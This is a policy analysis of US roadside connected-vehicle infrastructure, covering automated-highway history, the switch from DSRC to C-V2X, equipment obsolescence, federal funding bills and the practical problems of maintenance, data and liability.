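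Poorer drivers would be slower to get radios, because radios come in new cars and they mostly buy old ones. A city that put roadside units where radio-equipped traffic was heaviest would tend to serve its richest districts first. Even if radios were mandatory in new cars, many poorer drivers would wait more than a decade to get one through the used-car market. They would benefit sooner from equipment that works without a radio in the car, such as lit lane markers, or cameras that let an ambulance set off as soon as a car crashes.

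## Standards, and equipment that ages faster than roads

The Interstate design standards gave drivers similar lanes, curves and ramps in every state, but a road that fell short of them was still useful because drivers could slow down for a narrow stretch. By contrast, if a car and a roadside unit use different radio frequencies, signals or message formats, the car receives nothing it can use.

Incompatible radio standards also reduce the number of vehicles that can communicate with each other. If 30% of vehicles have a V2V radio, splitting those radios equally between two standards halves the share of vehicle pairs that can communicate, from 9% to 4.5%.

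Common standards therefore matter more for radios than for pavement, but they are also harder to choose. The Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998) points out that engineers had years of experience with toll roads and parkways before 1956, which helped governments agree on how to design the Interstates. Officials had no comparable experience when they tried to choose a design for automated highways in the 1990s or reserved a radio band for vehicles in 1999.

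### The Automated Highway System

In 1991 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway and vehicle, and to aim for a working road or test track by 1997. The department went further and planned to choose and test a preferred national design by 2002. A consortium of nine organisations began work in October 1994. Its members included General Motors, Lockheed Martin, the engineering firm Bechtel, California's transportation department, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California's PATH research programme.

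Early studies for the department identified magnetic markers and overhead wires as the most promising ways to keep a car in its lane, and suggested that infrastructure-based systems might be the most cost-effective.

California PATH built the best-known design, a platoon of eight Buick LeSabres that steered by magnets. The magnets lay four feet apart along the centre of the lane, according to PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*. Sensors under each car's bumpers measured the magnetic field. A computer used the field's strength to calculate how far the car was from the centre, and a motor turned the steering column to bring it back. The system kept the car within three inches of the centre and also worked in rain and snow. Installers could place each magnet with either pole facing up, so a row of magnets could also encode information about upcoming curves and exits in binary.

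Each car measured the gap ahead by radar. It also received the speed and acceleration of the car ahead and of the platoon's leader by radio, fifty times a second. The leader's data helped because small errors could grow as they passed down the line if each car reacted only to the one in front. The cars stayed within 20 centimetres of a 6.5-metre gap at up to full highway speed.

The purpose of driving so close together was to fit more cars into a lane. Eight cars of about 5.1 metres, seven gaps of 6.5 metres and 60 metres of clear road before the next platoon take up 146 metres. At 65 mph, or 104,600 metres an hour:

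*104,600 ÷ 146 × 8 cars ≈ 5,700 cars per hour*

PATH took off a quarter to allow for cars joining and leaving, which left about 4,300. Human drivers manage about 2,000.

PATH also argued that short gaps made crashes milder, because the cars would touch before they could build up much difference in speed. The speed of impact depends on the gap:

*impact speed = √(2 × difference in braking × gap)*

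If one car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the car behind does not brake, they collide at a relative speed of about 14 km/h if they started one metre apart, and about 37 km/h if they started 6.5 metres apart. The argument is therefore stronger for the gaps of under two metres that PATH hoped to reach than for the 6.5-metre gap it demonstrated.

### San Diego, August 1997

The consortium showed the platoon and six other systems from 7 to 10 August 1997 on 7.6 miles of carpool lanes on Interstate 15 in San Diego. The platoon ran for several weeks in all and gave rides to over a thousand visitors, according to *Design and Experimental Implementation of Longitudinal Control*.

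Carnegie Mellon's cars and buses drove on the same lanes without the magnets. *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) describes how they used a camera behind the mirror to find features parallel to the road, such as lane markers, pavement joints or the edge of the shoulder, and calculate the curve ahead. Radar detected other vehicles. The team designed the cars to mix with ordinary traffic, so that people could buy them one at a time. PATH's platoons would probably have needed their own lanes, which Thorpe and colleagues considered an easier engineering problem but a harder social one.

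Most later developers also did without equipment in the road. If the department had chosen magnets in 2002, fitting one lane in each direction on all 49,000 miles of Interstate would have taken about 129 million of them. Magnets need no power and wear out slowly, so most would probably still work, but automated cars would hardly need them.

Other equipment in the road has physically worn out. General Motors built a car that followed a buried cable in the 1950s, so an Interstate programme that included automation from the start might have chosen cables. At a Nevada test track in the 1990s, automated trucks followed a similar cable for more than 800,000 kilometres. The trucks flexed the asphalt and gradually pulled the cable through its conduit until it snapped. Where installers had laid the cable slightly out of line, the trucks wore grooves in the pavement, and the track's owners had to replace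 both the cable and the pavement.

### Why federal support ended

By January 1997, before anyone rode in the Buicks, the department was considering a move from full automation to systems that help human drivers avoid crashes. *Surface Transportation* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), gave two reasons. Almost nobody in the administration would support research that might take 20 or 30 years to produce benefits, and the consortium had found little enthusiasm among state highway agencies, local planners and environmental groups.

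The states objected mainly on practical grounds. Many officials doubted that their states, which would own the dedicated lanes, could afford them or defend them politically. Yet the consortium's simulations suggested that automated cars would add little capacity in mixed traffic, while platoons in dedicated lanes could carry up to 11,000 vehicles an hour.

In December 1997 the department said it would withdraw its funding. The 1991 highway act had expired, which left research money short and hastened the decision. The Transportation Research Board's review committee agreed with the withdrawal. It doubted that anyone could have settled on a national design in seven years, and it criticised the department for asking one consortium both to evaluate automated highways and to promote them. The committee found that the consortium had tended to emphasise results that favoured early deployment.

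Safety was another reason for the change of course. The federal vehicle safety regulator estimated that driver-assistance systems could prevent about one million of the country's 6.4 million crashes a year. LAist reports that some of the features shown in San Diego, such as lane-departure warnings and adaptive cruise control, later reached ordinary cars. Carmakers could sell them without waiting for states to alter their roads.

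### What the programme cost

Critics of smart roads often greatly overstate the size of the automated highway programme's failure. Reason's *Government Roadblock* puts the programme's cost at $650 million and dates the platoon demonstration to 22 July 1999, which is wrong by two years. The $650 million matches what Congress authorised in 1991 for all intelligent transport research and demonstrations over six years, and automated highways received only about a tenth of that research budget.

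The best figure comes from GAO, which reported that the department committed about $72 million from fiscal year 1993 to 1997, with $14 million for early studies and $58 million for the consortium. The full seven-year plan would have cost $202 million, with the department paying up to 80%. The Independent reported in 1997 that the consortium had spent $20 million, which is close to its average annual federal budget.

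At $72 million, the programme was a fairly cheap way to learn that states did not want dedicated lanes. The country would have lost far more if it had chosen a design on schedule and started building it.

### Two radios for one band

In 1999 the FCC reserved 75 megahertz of spectrum for road safety, from 5.850 to 5.925 gigahertz. It chose a technology called dedicated short-range communications (DSRC). A rival, cellular V2X (C-V2X), arrived much later. The FCC could not have chosen it in 1999 because its first standard built on 4G mobile technology, which did not exist yet.

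DSRC is related to Wi-Fi. Each radio checks the channel and transmits if it is quiet, or waits for a short random time if it is busy. This method is simple, but on a crowded road two radios are more likely to transmit at once and interfere with each other's messages.

C-V2X divides the channel into frequency blocks and time slots a thousandth of a second long. Each radio picks a slot that has recently been free and keeps it for its next several messages. The radios need a shared clock, which they normally get from satellites. Although the C stands for "cellular", the radios can send messages directly to one another without a phone network.

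A DSRC radio cannot decode a C-V2X signal, even if the message inside is identical. It is harder to say which radio performs better. *Synergizing Roadway Infrastructure Investment with Digital Infrastructure for Infrastructure-Based Connected Vehicle Applications* (Khan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2018) lists a range of 300 metres for DSRC and up to 29 kilometres for 4G. But the 4G figure describes a phone network with masts, not direct messages between cars, so these ranges do not show which radio is better.

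In the mid-2010s, DSRC looked like the safe choice. Khan and colleagues report that 53 of the 78 cities that entered a federal "Smart City" competition proposed using it. General Motors fitted it to a Cadillac, and Toyota planned to put it in Lexus cars from 2021. The Department of Transportation proposed requiring V2V radios in new cars but never finished the rule.

The FCC changed its rules for the band in 2020, giving the lower 45 megahertz to indoor Wi-Fi and keeping 30 for vehicles, which would have to use C-V2X. The FCC (2020) wrote that DSRC had "barely been deployed" in more than 20 years. It expected the change to bring $17.2 billion in benefits between 2022 and 2025, and thought the cost would probably be less than $500 million. ITS America and the state highway officials' association sued to recover the spectrum, but a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022.

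The next four years were awkward for equipment buyers because the FCC had announced the end of DSRC but had not finished the technical rules for its replacement, C-V2X. The FCC let some applicants install C-V2X under waivers from April 2023, and it adopted final rules in November 2024 in *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024).

### What happens to the old equipment

DSRC must shut down on 14 December 2026. The FCC will then delete the remaining DSRC roadside units from its licences (FCC, 2025). It has been more flexible about radios in vehicles, because it expects owners to replace or abandon them and thinks any that keep transmitting will cause little interference. 5GAA's *5.9 GHz Second Report and Order* (2025) explains that owners who installed C-V2X under a waiver can keep using it.

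Utah had one of the larger DSRC networks. Its transportation department told the FCC that it could not switch off its vehicle radios remotely and would replace them at night to limit disruption. The department asked for compensation, preferably from the companies that would profit from the new Wi-Fi spectrum. The FCC refused, quoting a Supreme Court ruling that "[n]o licensee obtains any vested interest in any frequency."

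A state that builds a radio network owns the equipment but not the spectrum, so one federal department can encourage it to build while an independent commission takes away the spectrum the equipment needs. This is a serious difference from the Interstates, where states owned the land under the road and no federal agency could reassign two of the lanes to another use 20 years later.

The smaller band may also limit what roadside sensing stations can do. The Institute of Transportation Engineers warned the FCC that vehicles would probably lose "collective perception" messages, which a station could send to report a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. Carmakers and 5GAA, an industry group promoting C-V2X, asked for another 40 megahertz. The FCC replied that 30 megahertz was enough for basic safety and that the industry should test the limits of that band first.

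C-V2X could repeat the problem, since it comes in successive versions called releases. The chipmaker Autotalks told the FCC that Releases 14, 15 and 16 could not communicate with one another, and wanted the rules to name specific releases. T-Mobile objected that this would freeze the technology. The FCC named none, and said it expected the industry to make old and new equipment compatible. Flaherty reports in *Farewell DSRC as US finally adopts 5.9GHz for 5G V2X* that Autotalks had meanwhile tested a 5G version of its chip for production in 2026. Manufacturers can combine old and new radios in one device, but the FCC's expectation does not oblige them to.

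### Lock-in and its opposite

The FCC could abandon DSRC cheaply because so few people had it, so DSRC did not cause lock-in in the usual sense. If cities had equipped all 330,000 of the country's traffic lights, replacing the roadside radios at $7,000 to $15,000 each would have cost $2.3 billion to $5.0 billion, and replacing the radios in millions of cars would have added much more. Advocates of government leadership could point out that a mandate might have kept DSRC in use, but every new car with a DSRC radio would have raised the cost of switching to anything better.

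The FCC's rules created a different kind of lock-in because, until the waivers, nobody could run an ordinary C-V2X service in the band, even where there was no DSRC equipment to replace. The rules also kept Wi-Fi out of spectrum that vehicles hardly used. If the FCC's estimate of $17.2 billion over four years is right, delay was costing about $4.3 billion a year by then.

### Replacing a network before it is finished

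The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, the federal deployment plan from 2024, covers the 13 years from 2024 to 2036. Congress originally allowed 13 years for the Interstates too. But if roadside units last ten years and crews install them at an even rate, the units from the first three years will wear out before the programme ends:

*share replaced before completion = (13 − 10) ÷ 13 ≈ 23%*

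The share rises quickly if the equipment has a shorter life or the programme runs late. The table shows how many replacements crews would have to install before completing the network, as a percentage of its planned size. Above 100%, crews would replace some units more than once.

| Life of each unit | 13-year programme | 20-year programme | 40-year programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 115% | 200% | 450% |
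| 10 years | 23% | 50% | 150% |
| 15 years | 0% | 25% | 88% |

Four years is the replacement cycle that Kloeker and colleagues assumed for German sensing stations, and the Interstates took about 40 years to build.

Covering the Interstates would take about 315,000 sensing stations, or 24,200 a year for 13 years. Because the equipment lasts ten years, the complete network would need 31,500 replacements a year, so the annual work would increase after the programme ends. If the government kept paying for only 24,200 stations a year, the network would never grow beyond 242,000, or 77% of the plan.

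This assumes that units wear out on a predictable schedule, but a change of standard affects every unit at once. If regulators retired the radio after ten years and gave two years' notice, as the FCC did with DSRC, crews would have to replace 242,000 radios in two years, five times the normal installation rate.

### The value of waiting

The case for waiting is stronger when a road authority expects the standard to change. Suppose a roadside unit costs $10,000, and there is a 30% chance that a new standard will soon make it useless. By waiting until the question is settled, the authority avoids an expected loss of $3,000, but it gives up the unit's benefits in the meantime. Leaving aside interest and falling prices, it should wait if:

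*chance of early replacement × cost of the unit > yearly benefit × years of delay*

Waiting is worthwhile for up to two years at a quiet junction where the unit would bring benefits of $1,500 a year, but only for up to about eight weeks at a dangerous one where it would bring $20,000 a year. The same uncertainty can therefore justify building at one junction and waiting at another, which is a reason to avoid a uniform national timetable.

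Between 2017 and 2024, waiting was a good policy for most American cities because it kept them from buying DSRC units that they would soon have to remove. But when the equipment works, waiting can lead to deaths that it would have prevented. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If a complete national system prevented 1% of those deaths, delaying the whole programme by two years would eventually lead to 800 more deaths. If it prevented 0.1%, the figure would be 80. Nobody has measured the percentage, so neither those who favour waiting nor those who favour faster deployment can show that their timetable would do less harm.

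Roadside warnings may help most while people still do most of the driving. An authority that waits for the perfect radio could install it just as advances in vehicles make it unnecessary. In that case, the authority would have done better to build early at its worst junctions, or not to build at all.

### What lasts longer than a radio

The best reply to these worries is that the poles, power lines and fibre-optic cable can serve several generations of radio. The official estimate for equipping a junction is $50,000, while deploying a roadside unit by itself costs $7,000 to $15,000. If those figures are comparable, the radio accounts for 14 to 30% of the total, and replacing 23% of the radios early would add only 3 to 7% to the original cost.

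Message formats can also outlast radios. The standard American message that gives a vehicle's position, speed and heading works over both DSRC and C-V2X. A city that changed its radios could keep much of its software and its data on junction layouts. A format for lane closures is even less likely to become obsolete, since the data can reach cars over any network.

The reply is weaker for sensing stations, where cameras, lidar and computers make up more of the cost. Even the poles may end up in the wrong places, since sensors with twice today's range would make half of them unnecessary.

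Governments can reduce the risk by buying in stages. A state might equip its 50 worst junctions, measure the results for two years and then decide whether to order more. If the standard changes, the state loses 50 radios instead of 5,000. It can also take advantage of lower prices and better equipment in later orders. But buying in stages leaves the state with several generations of equipment that must work together, and gives carmakers less reason to expect a national network.

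Technology-neutral procurement means that a government specifies a result and lets suppliers decide how to achieve it. A contract might require the supplier to detect 99% of stopped vehicles within ten seconds, whether by radar, camera or some later invention. This works well when only the state uses the equipment, as when it buys traffic data, but badly for radios, because the receiver is in somebody else's car. Two suppliers could both meet their contracts with radios that cannot communicate with each other. Transport Topics' *DOT Safety Plan Promotes Wireless Communications on Roadways* lists differences between suppliers among the obstacles that the Department of Transportation recognised in 2024.

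Roadside units with radios for both the old and new standards could help during a transition. The United States has roughly 850 vehicles for every traffic light, so putting the extra radio at junctions is much cheaper than putting one in every car. This would keep V2I services working for older vehicles, although old and new cars still could not exchange messages directly. Both radios would also need spectrum. The FCC refused a request from car-parts makers to set aside 10 megahertz for DSRC during the transition, partly because the arrangement would have been temporary.

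Cars last about 20 years, so a radio fitted at the factory in 2026 could still be on the road in 2046. Roadside units that last ten years would need replacing twice in that time, and each new generation would have to keep sending messages the old car could read. Carmakers would need a long-term commitment from the FCC or Congress to keep the standard and its spectrum in place, because better purchasing by the states cannot guarantee this compatibility.

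## Who would pay, own and maintain a national roadside network

A radio that stays in a car for 20 years is useful only if someone keeps the roadside units working for that long. Under the Interstate model, the federal government would pay for most of the construction from earmarked taxes, and the states would own and maintain the network. Both parts look doubtful for roadside electronics in 2026, because the earmarked taxes no longer cover existing spending and maintenance, which would fall to the states, could be most of the cost.

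### The 2024 federal plan

The federal V2X plan of August 2024 set targets for three dates. The National Highway System in the table consists of the Interstates and other major roads.

| Target | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway System with V2X | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Junctions with traffic lights in the 75 largest metropolitan areas | 25% | 50% | 85% |
| Junctions nationwide | None set | 40% | 75% |
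| Carmakers | Two commit to suitable radios | Five models can use the band | Six makers sell cars that use it |

The U.S. Department of Transportation calls the plan's targets "aspirational" and says they come with neither a mandate nor dedicated federal money. It expects road authorities to lead on roadside equipment and companies to take over as the market matures. Its own role is to lend equipment, train staff, help with standards and provide "seed funding".

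The seed funding was small, with about $200 million of grant-funded V2X projects under way in 2024. At the official estimate of $50,000 a junction, $200 million would equip only 4,000 junctions, or 1.2% of the country's traffic lights, even if the grants paid for nothing else. Equipping 75% of the traffic lights would cost about $12.4 billion, roughly 60 times as much.

The plan also does not define what counts as a highway with V2X, so it is unclear what would meet its targets. Wyoming put a radio about every five miles along Interstate 80, but a radio every few hundred metres would provide a very different service. The U.S. Department of Transportation intended to decide later on the criteria, the starting point and a way to track progress.

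The targets for carmakers are much weaker than those for roads. If five models had radios and each sold 200,000 cars a year, the share of the country's vehicles with radios would grow by only about 0.4 percentage points a year. By then, road authorities would have equipped half the National Highway System for very few users.

Some of the plan's evidence is weak too. Its largest figure is a 2017 estimate that two types of vehicle-to-vehicle warning could save 987 to 1,366 lives a year. That estimate depends on radios in nearly all cars, not on roadside units, and the department had already withdrawn its proposal to require those radios. The plan also credits Tampa's pilot with preventing 21 potential pedestrian crashes, but Balke and colleagues' figures for the same pilot imply only about four correct pedestrian warnings.

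The FCC met one of the 2028 targets within three months by adopting its final rules for C-V2X. By April 2024 it had already granted 50 waivers to organisations that wanted to start sooner. A waiver only permits an organisation to install radios, so the number of waivers is a poor guide to how many radios are in use. The department's newer programme, Connected Corridors, starts with lane-closure data, which doesn't need roadside radios. The 2024 plan was never binding, so an administration can abandon it without repealing anything.

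### Why the Highway Trust Fund runs short

A driver's contribution to the trust fund depends on fuel, not distance:

*tax paid = miles driven ÷ miles per gallon × tax per gallon*

The federal tax on petrol has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, and inflation has cut its value by more than half. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year in a car that does 20 miles per gallon pays about $110 in tax. At 40 miles per gallon the tax is $55, and the owner of an electric car pays nothing. Planetizen's *To extend surface transit funding, senate leader suggests government bailout* (2026) attributes the Highway Trust Fund's troubles since 2008 to better fuel efficiency and slower growth in driving.

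The 1956 pay-as-you-go rule required cuts to the states' money when revenue fell short, but Congress now covers the shortfall from the general budget. The 2021 infrastructure law transferred $118 billion, or $23.6 billion for each of its five years.

Another transfer may come soon. The fund has separate accounts for highways and public transport, and Planetizen reports that experts expect the public transport account to run out by late summer 2027, though the article's subheading refers to the whole fund. One expert estimated the shortfall at $2 billion. Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for highways, suggested a transfer of perhaps $5 billion.

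A roadside programme financed by the fund would therefore depend partly on general taxes and borrowing. There is a case for this, since pedestrians and other people who buy no fuel would also benefit. But unless Congress found new revenue, the programme would lack the guarantee that won over drivers and states in 1956.

### The BUILD America 250 Act

The 2021 law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In May, Sam Graves, the Republican chairman of the House transportation committee, and Rick Larsen, its senior Democrat, introduced a five-year replacement. Graves called it the "most important surface transportation bill since President Eisenhower built the Interstate Highway System", according to ENR's *House Lays Out Multiyear Transportation Funding Plans in BUILD America 250*.

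The bill would authorise $580 billion for roads, public transport and railways. ACEC's *BUILD America 250 Act* (2026), an engineering trade group's summary, puts the trust fund's share at $475 billion, about 4% more than under the 2021 law, and the highway total at $375 billion. If prices rose 2.5% a year, 4% more money would buy about 8% less than the original amount did five years earlier.

Graves's comparison fits the bill's funding method better than its purpose. Nearly 90% of the money would be distributed by formula, according to AMPO's *The BUILD America 250 Act Legislative Guide*, written for regional planning bodies. But the 1956 act paid for a specific network of roads, and this bill has no new network to finish. A county engineer in Ohio told ASCE (2026), the civil engineers' society, "We're back to the traditional format."

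Digital infrastructure gets a legal definition but no large fund of its own, though states could pay for it from several existing programmes. The definition covers public and private technology that creates, exchanges, secures or uses data, from sensors and routers to software for managing construction. A state could therefore spend money on digital infrastructure by buying only construction software, without installing any roadside radios.

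House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *BUILD America 250 Act*, the committee's section-by-section summary, lists several smaller provisions that would affect roadside systems:

- States could use federal money for backup power for traffic management, which would have helped in the San Francisco power cut.
- A grant programme for transport technology, SMART, would favour equipment that is "not widely deployed". A city that wanted the same radios as its neighbours might therefore rank below one with a novel idea, although a network needs the same equipment everywhere.
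- After a year, the department could no longer buy or fund lidar from certain foreign countries and companies. The Secretary could grant waivers, and the ban would not apply to purchases for transport safety. Sensing stations might qualify for that exemption, but a state would want to know before ordering them.
- The department would have to set a minimum standard for how well lane markings reflect light, including in the wet. Human drivers and cameras would both benefit, so this is closer to the old Interstate standards than anything the bill does for radios.

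The rules for automated trucks are more ambitious. Manufacturers would have to report to the government and present a safety case, a documented argument that the truck is safe, and operators would have duties too. The Secretary's existing power to override state truck rules would extend to automated trucks. The bill would also allow warning beacons on the cab when a truck stops on the road, because a driverless truck has nobody to put out warning triangles. Roads & Bridges' *A Closer Look at the BUILD America 250 Act* reports that supporters call this the first comprehensive federal framework for automated commercial vehicles. The bill would give truck makers common rules across state lines without building anything beside the road.

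To raise revenue, the bill would have states collect $130 a year for each electric car and $35 for each plug-in hybrid. The fees would rise by $5 every two years from 2029, up to limits of $150 and $50. A state that failed to comply would lose highway money equal to 125% of what it owed.

A $130 annual fee would charge the owner of an electric car as much as a driver pays in fuel tax for about 14,000 miles a year at 20 miles per gallon, or 28,000 miles at 40. That is reasonable compared with an ordinary car but high compared with an efficient one. The fee would still fall far short of what the fund needs, because raising $23.6 billion a year would take about 180 million electric cars, and each one that replaced a petrol car would also reduce fuel tax revenue.

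The bill would continue trials of a per-mile charge that would be the same for all cars. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so a charge of 0.7 cents a mile would raise roughly the same $23.6 billion. Congress could add a fraction of a cent for roadside equipment, but most drivers would then be paying for messages their cars cannot receive.

### What Congress did next

The committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 21 May. The Senate had no version yet, and in June its leaders blamed the delay on the number of committees involved (Roll Call, *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge*, 2026). In July, Graves postponed a vote by the full House until after the August recess (Ogozalek, *Graves*, 2026).

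Congress then extended the old programmes to 11 December. The Senate voted 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026) from APTA, the public transport association. The extension kept the trust fund programmes at their 2026 level but left out the 2021 law's advance appropriations, which were guaranteed in addition to the trust fund money. As a result, federal spending fell by 20% on public transport and by 81% on passenger rail.

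The full House had still not debated the bill by 6 November, when Davis (2026), of the advocacy group Transportation for America, gave it little chance in the remaining session in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. Democrats had just won the House, and Larsen, who is due to take over the committee, wanted to start from the bill in the new Congress. Davis opposed this because he thought the bill kept a failing system going without tying the money to results. He also noted that up to a third of the committee's seats could change hands.

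In early December, Capito wanted to extend the existing highway programmes again, to September 2027. On 9 December the House was preparing to vote on a separate stopgap to fund government agencies until 19 March, according to Associated Press' *The House tees up a short-term government funding bill* (2026). Funding agencies does not automatically renew the highway programmes, although Congress had done both in one law in September.

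The BUILD America 250 Act will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, states will be planning from one funding extension to the next, which is easier to do for pavement repairs than for a network that takes 13 years to build.

### ITS America's formula proposal

ITS America wants Congress to fund digital infrastructure by formula, which is the closest current proposal to the Interstate model. Every state would receive a predictable sum without competing for grants. A city could then hire permanent staff and order equipment over several years, and carmakers would have some reason to expect roadside radios beyond the few places that win grants.

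The House bill only partly addressed the problem. In a letter to the committee, ITS America (2026) praised its treatment of digital infrastructure but asked for "greater directed investment in technology" to give agencies certainty. Without that direction, a state can spend eligible money on bridges instead of radios. A state engineer who has to choose between a failing bridge and a radio that few cars can use will choose the bridge, usually rightly.

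Suppose Congress reserved 1% of the bill's core highway formula money for V2X. AMPO gives the core total for 2027 as $56.9 billion, so the reserve would be $569 million. If states added a 20% share of their own, they would have $712 million to spend:

*$712 million ÷ $50,000 per junction ≈ 14,200 junctions a year*

Equipping all 330,000 traffic lights would take 23 years. If each installation lasted ten years and cost the full $50,000 to replace, replacements would use up the whole budget once the network reached 142,000 traffic lights, or 43% of the total. If the poles and cables lasted and crews had to replace only the radios, at $7,000 to $15,000 each, the same budget could eventually maintain all 330,000.

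Copying the 1956 cost-to-complete formula would be harder, because a V2X network has no fixed map and nobody has decided how many radios make a road complete. Congress could instead divide the money among states according to their number of traffic lights or volume of traffic. Either method would be simple but wouldn't ensure that states used the money to connect their networks to those of neighbouring states.

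### What a national network would cost

Estimates vary widely because they describe different systems. The table shows figures from the pilots and Germany applied to American roads, along with the Day One memo's proposal for 5G.

| Network | Cost | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Radios on all Interstates at Wyoming's spacing | $65 million to $139 million | Deploying about 9,300 units |
| V2X at every traffic light | $16.5 billion | Equipping 330,000 junctions, without upkeep |
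| Sensing stations along all Interstates | €63 billion | 315,000 stations, with 15 years of upkeep |
| 5G along 75% of the road network | $200 billion | The Day One estimate |

The most expensive version of a national roadside network would cost more than a thousand times as much as the cheapest, and a politician who promises to "digitise the highways" could mean any version.

In the Day One memo, Kelley and colleagues also estimated that 5G along 1% of the road network would cost $6 billion. The United States has about 4.2 million miles of public road, so this works out to about $143,000 a mile, compared with $63,000 a mile in their estimate for 75% of the network. At the higher rate, covering 75% would cost $450 billion.

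The average cost could be lower if the first 1% is in crowded cities, where fast 5G needs many short-range transmitters, and the rest relies on longer-range masts. But rural roads would then get slower connections than city streets. If the memo is right that full automation needs the fast service, $200 billion may not buy enough of it. The public bill should be smaller if the slower service is adequate, because phone companies already provide something close to it on many roads.

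Spread over five years, $200 billion would be $40 billion a year, or about 70% of the core highway formula money in the House bill. The Interstate sensing stations would cost €4.2 billion a year. Even at one dollar to the euro, that is 7% of that formula money, for little more than 1% of the country's road mileage.

### Formula money for electric car chargers

The 2021 law included a direct test of formula funding for roadside equipment. The National Electric Vehicle Infrastructure programme (NEVI) gave the states $5 billion over five years to put fast chargers along main roads, with the federal government paying up to 80% of the cost. The original rules called for stations no more than 50 miles apart and within a mile of the road, each able to charge four cars at once.

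The programme began slowly. Its first station opened in Ohio in December 2023, 25 months after the law, whereas Missouri awarded its first paving contract within five weeks of the 1956 act. By April 2025, NEVI and a smaller competitive programme, which together had $7.5 billion, had opened fewer than 400 charging ports.

The delay had ordinary causes. State highway departments, used to buying roads, had little experience of buying chargers. They had to write plans for federal approval, wait for technical standards that came out only in February 2023, choose private operators and get power companies to connect the sites. Rules on American-made parts slowed them further. Most of these were start-up problems, so the early count understates what the programme might have built in ten years. But a roadside programme would face similar problems, and its equipment would become outdated faster than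 a road does, even as states were still learning how to buy it.

In February 2025 the Trump administration suspended its approval of the states' plans. It kept paying for projects it had already committed to, but states could not start new ones with the remaining money. A group of states sued, and in June a federal judge ordered the department to restore funding to most of them. The department issued looser rules in August and let the programme resume.

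Formula funding therefore protected the states less than its reputation suggests. Congress had fixed each state's share, but the department could still stop the money by withdrawing approval of the plans. The House bill is meant to prevent similar interruptions to competitive grants. According to AMPO, it would bar the Secretary from terminating, withholding or delaying grants merely because they no longer matched the agency's priorities.

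The same bill would repeal NEVI. For four years, states would instead have to spend a set percentage of their congestion and air quality money on charging and other alternative fuels. That share would be 10% in 2027, or $289 million, compared with an average of $1 billion a year under NEVI. The bill would also end the competitive charging grants, according to ForConstructionPros. It has not passed, so NEVI remains law. But the program's five years of funding ended with fiscal year 2026, and the September extension did not add any more of the advance appropriations that had paid for it. States can still spend the NEVI money they have left.

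Roadside radios would be easier to install than chargers in one respect, because a road authority already owns the pole and the power supply at a traffic light. Chargers have an advantage that matters more over time, because drivers pay to use them and an operator loses money when one breaks. A city could leave a broken radio in place for months and lose no revenue, since nobody pays to receive a safety message.

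### Who would keep the equipment working

For the Interstates, the federal government dealt with one highway department in each state. States, counties and cities all own traffic lights, and thousands of these governments would have to take part in a national network. AMPO estimates that local governments would have access to nearly 22% of the federal transport money in the House bill. States would control most of the rest, so a formula that paid them for V2X would also have to ensure that the money reached the signals' owners.

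Paying for construction would leave those owners with most of the bill. In Kloeker and colleagues' German model, building the sensing stations accounts for 23% of the cost over 15 years. If Washington paid 90% of construction and nothing afterwards:

*federal share of lifetime cost = 90% × 23% ≈ 21%*

If the federal government also paid 90% of maintenance and replacement, its share would rise to about 82%. The definition of "construction" would therefore matter far more than the difference between an 80% and a 90% federal share.

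Federal law is already more flexible than it was in 1956. States can use some highway money for the running costs of traffic monitoring and control, and the House bill would extend this to backup power. But running costs compete with a state's other spending every year, and mayors get more public credit for opening new installations than for keeping old ones running.

Faults are also less visible than potholes. Drivers complain about a broken road, but if few cars have radios, hardly anyone will notice that a unit has stopped transmitting. The network would need automatic fault reports and someone to act on them. How often a unit works depends on the repair time as well as the failure rate:

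*time working = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time)*

About half the roadside units in the early Detroit test failed within a year, or roughly one failure per unit every 17 months. At that rate, a unit works 94% of the time if repairs take a month, but only 74% if they take six. Newer units should be more reliable, but slow repairs could offset much of that gain.

At that failure rate, 330,000 units would need about 230,000 repairs a year. A technician who made two repairs a day for 220 days could do 440, so the country would need only about 520 technicians. But the work would be spread among thousands of agencies, many too small to employ a specialist. A state or regional body could run a shared repair service, or hire a company and pay it only for the hours when each unit works.

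A federal programme could require a city to show who will repair the equipment, how quickly, and from what budget before funding it. Some poorer cities would be unable to show this, so the programme would need to help with their running costs or leave them without the equipment.

### Data and liability

A sensing station that detects pedestrians also records where people go. The 2024 plan advises operators to collect only the personal information they need, use it only for that need and keep it for the shortest practical time. The House bill requires privacy guidance for the department's own data tools. A city that buys stations from a company would still have to specify in its contract who may keep the recordings, sell the traffic data or give footage to the police.

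The city also needs rights to the data so that it can easily change suppliers. If the current supplier owns the map of each junction and the history of its faults, a competitor would have to start again without them, even if the poles are public and open to others. A contract can avoid this by giving the city a usable copy of everything the station produces.

One possible model for sharing data is a freight programme that the House bill would write into law. Companies already contribute information to it voluntarily, and the federal statistics bureau combines the data and removes identifying details. Robotaxi operators could report near misses and poorly marked closures in the same way without revealing their routes to one another.

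Liability is harder to settle by contract, because the injured person may not have signed one. Suppose a roadside unit broadcasts that a light is green when it is red, and an automated car enters the junction and hits a cyclist. The city may have entered the wrong timing data, the supplier may have written faulty software, or the carmaker may have designed a car that gave the message priority over its own cameras. A digital signature can show which unit sent the message, but not which party caused the error.

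American states often limit lawsuits against public bodies, especially over broad decisions such as how to design a road. They tend to give less protection to an agency that knew about a particular fault and failed to repair it. Automatic fault reports could therefore increase a city's legal risk, because they prove that it knew about a fault. A cautious city attorney might prefer that the city not install the system.

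A carmaker might also blame the city for an accident if a station that usually warns of pedestrians behind a bus was out of service that day. The city could reply that it never promised continuous coverage. Cities would have good reason to put that in writing, and carmakers would then have to design every car to drive safely without the stations.

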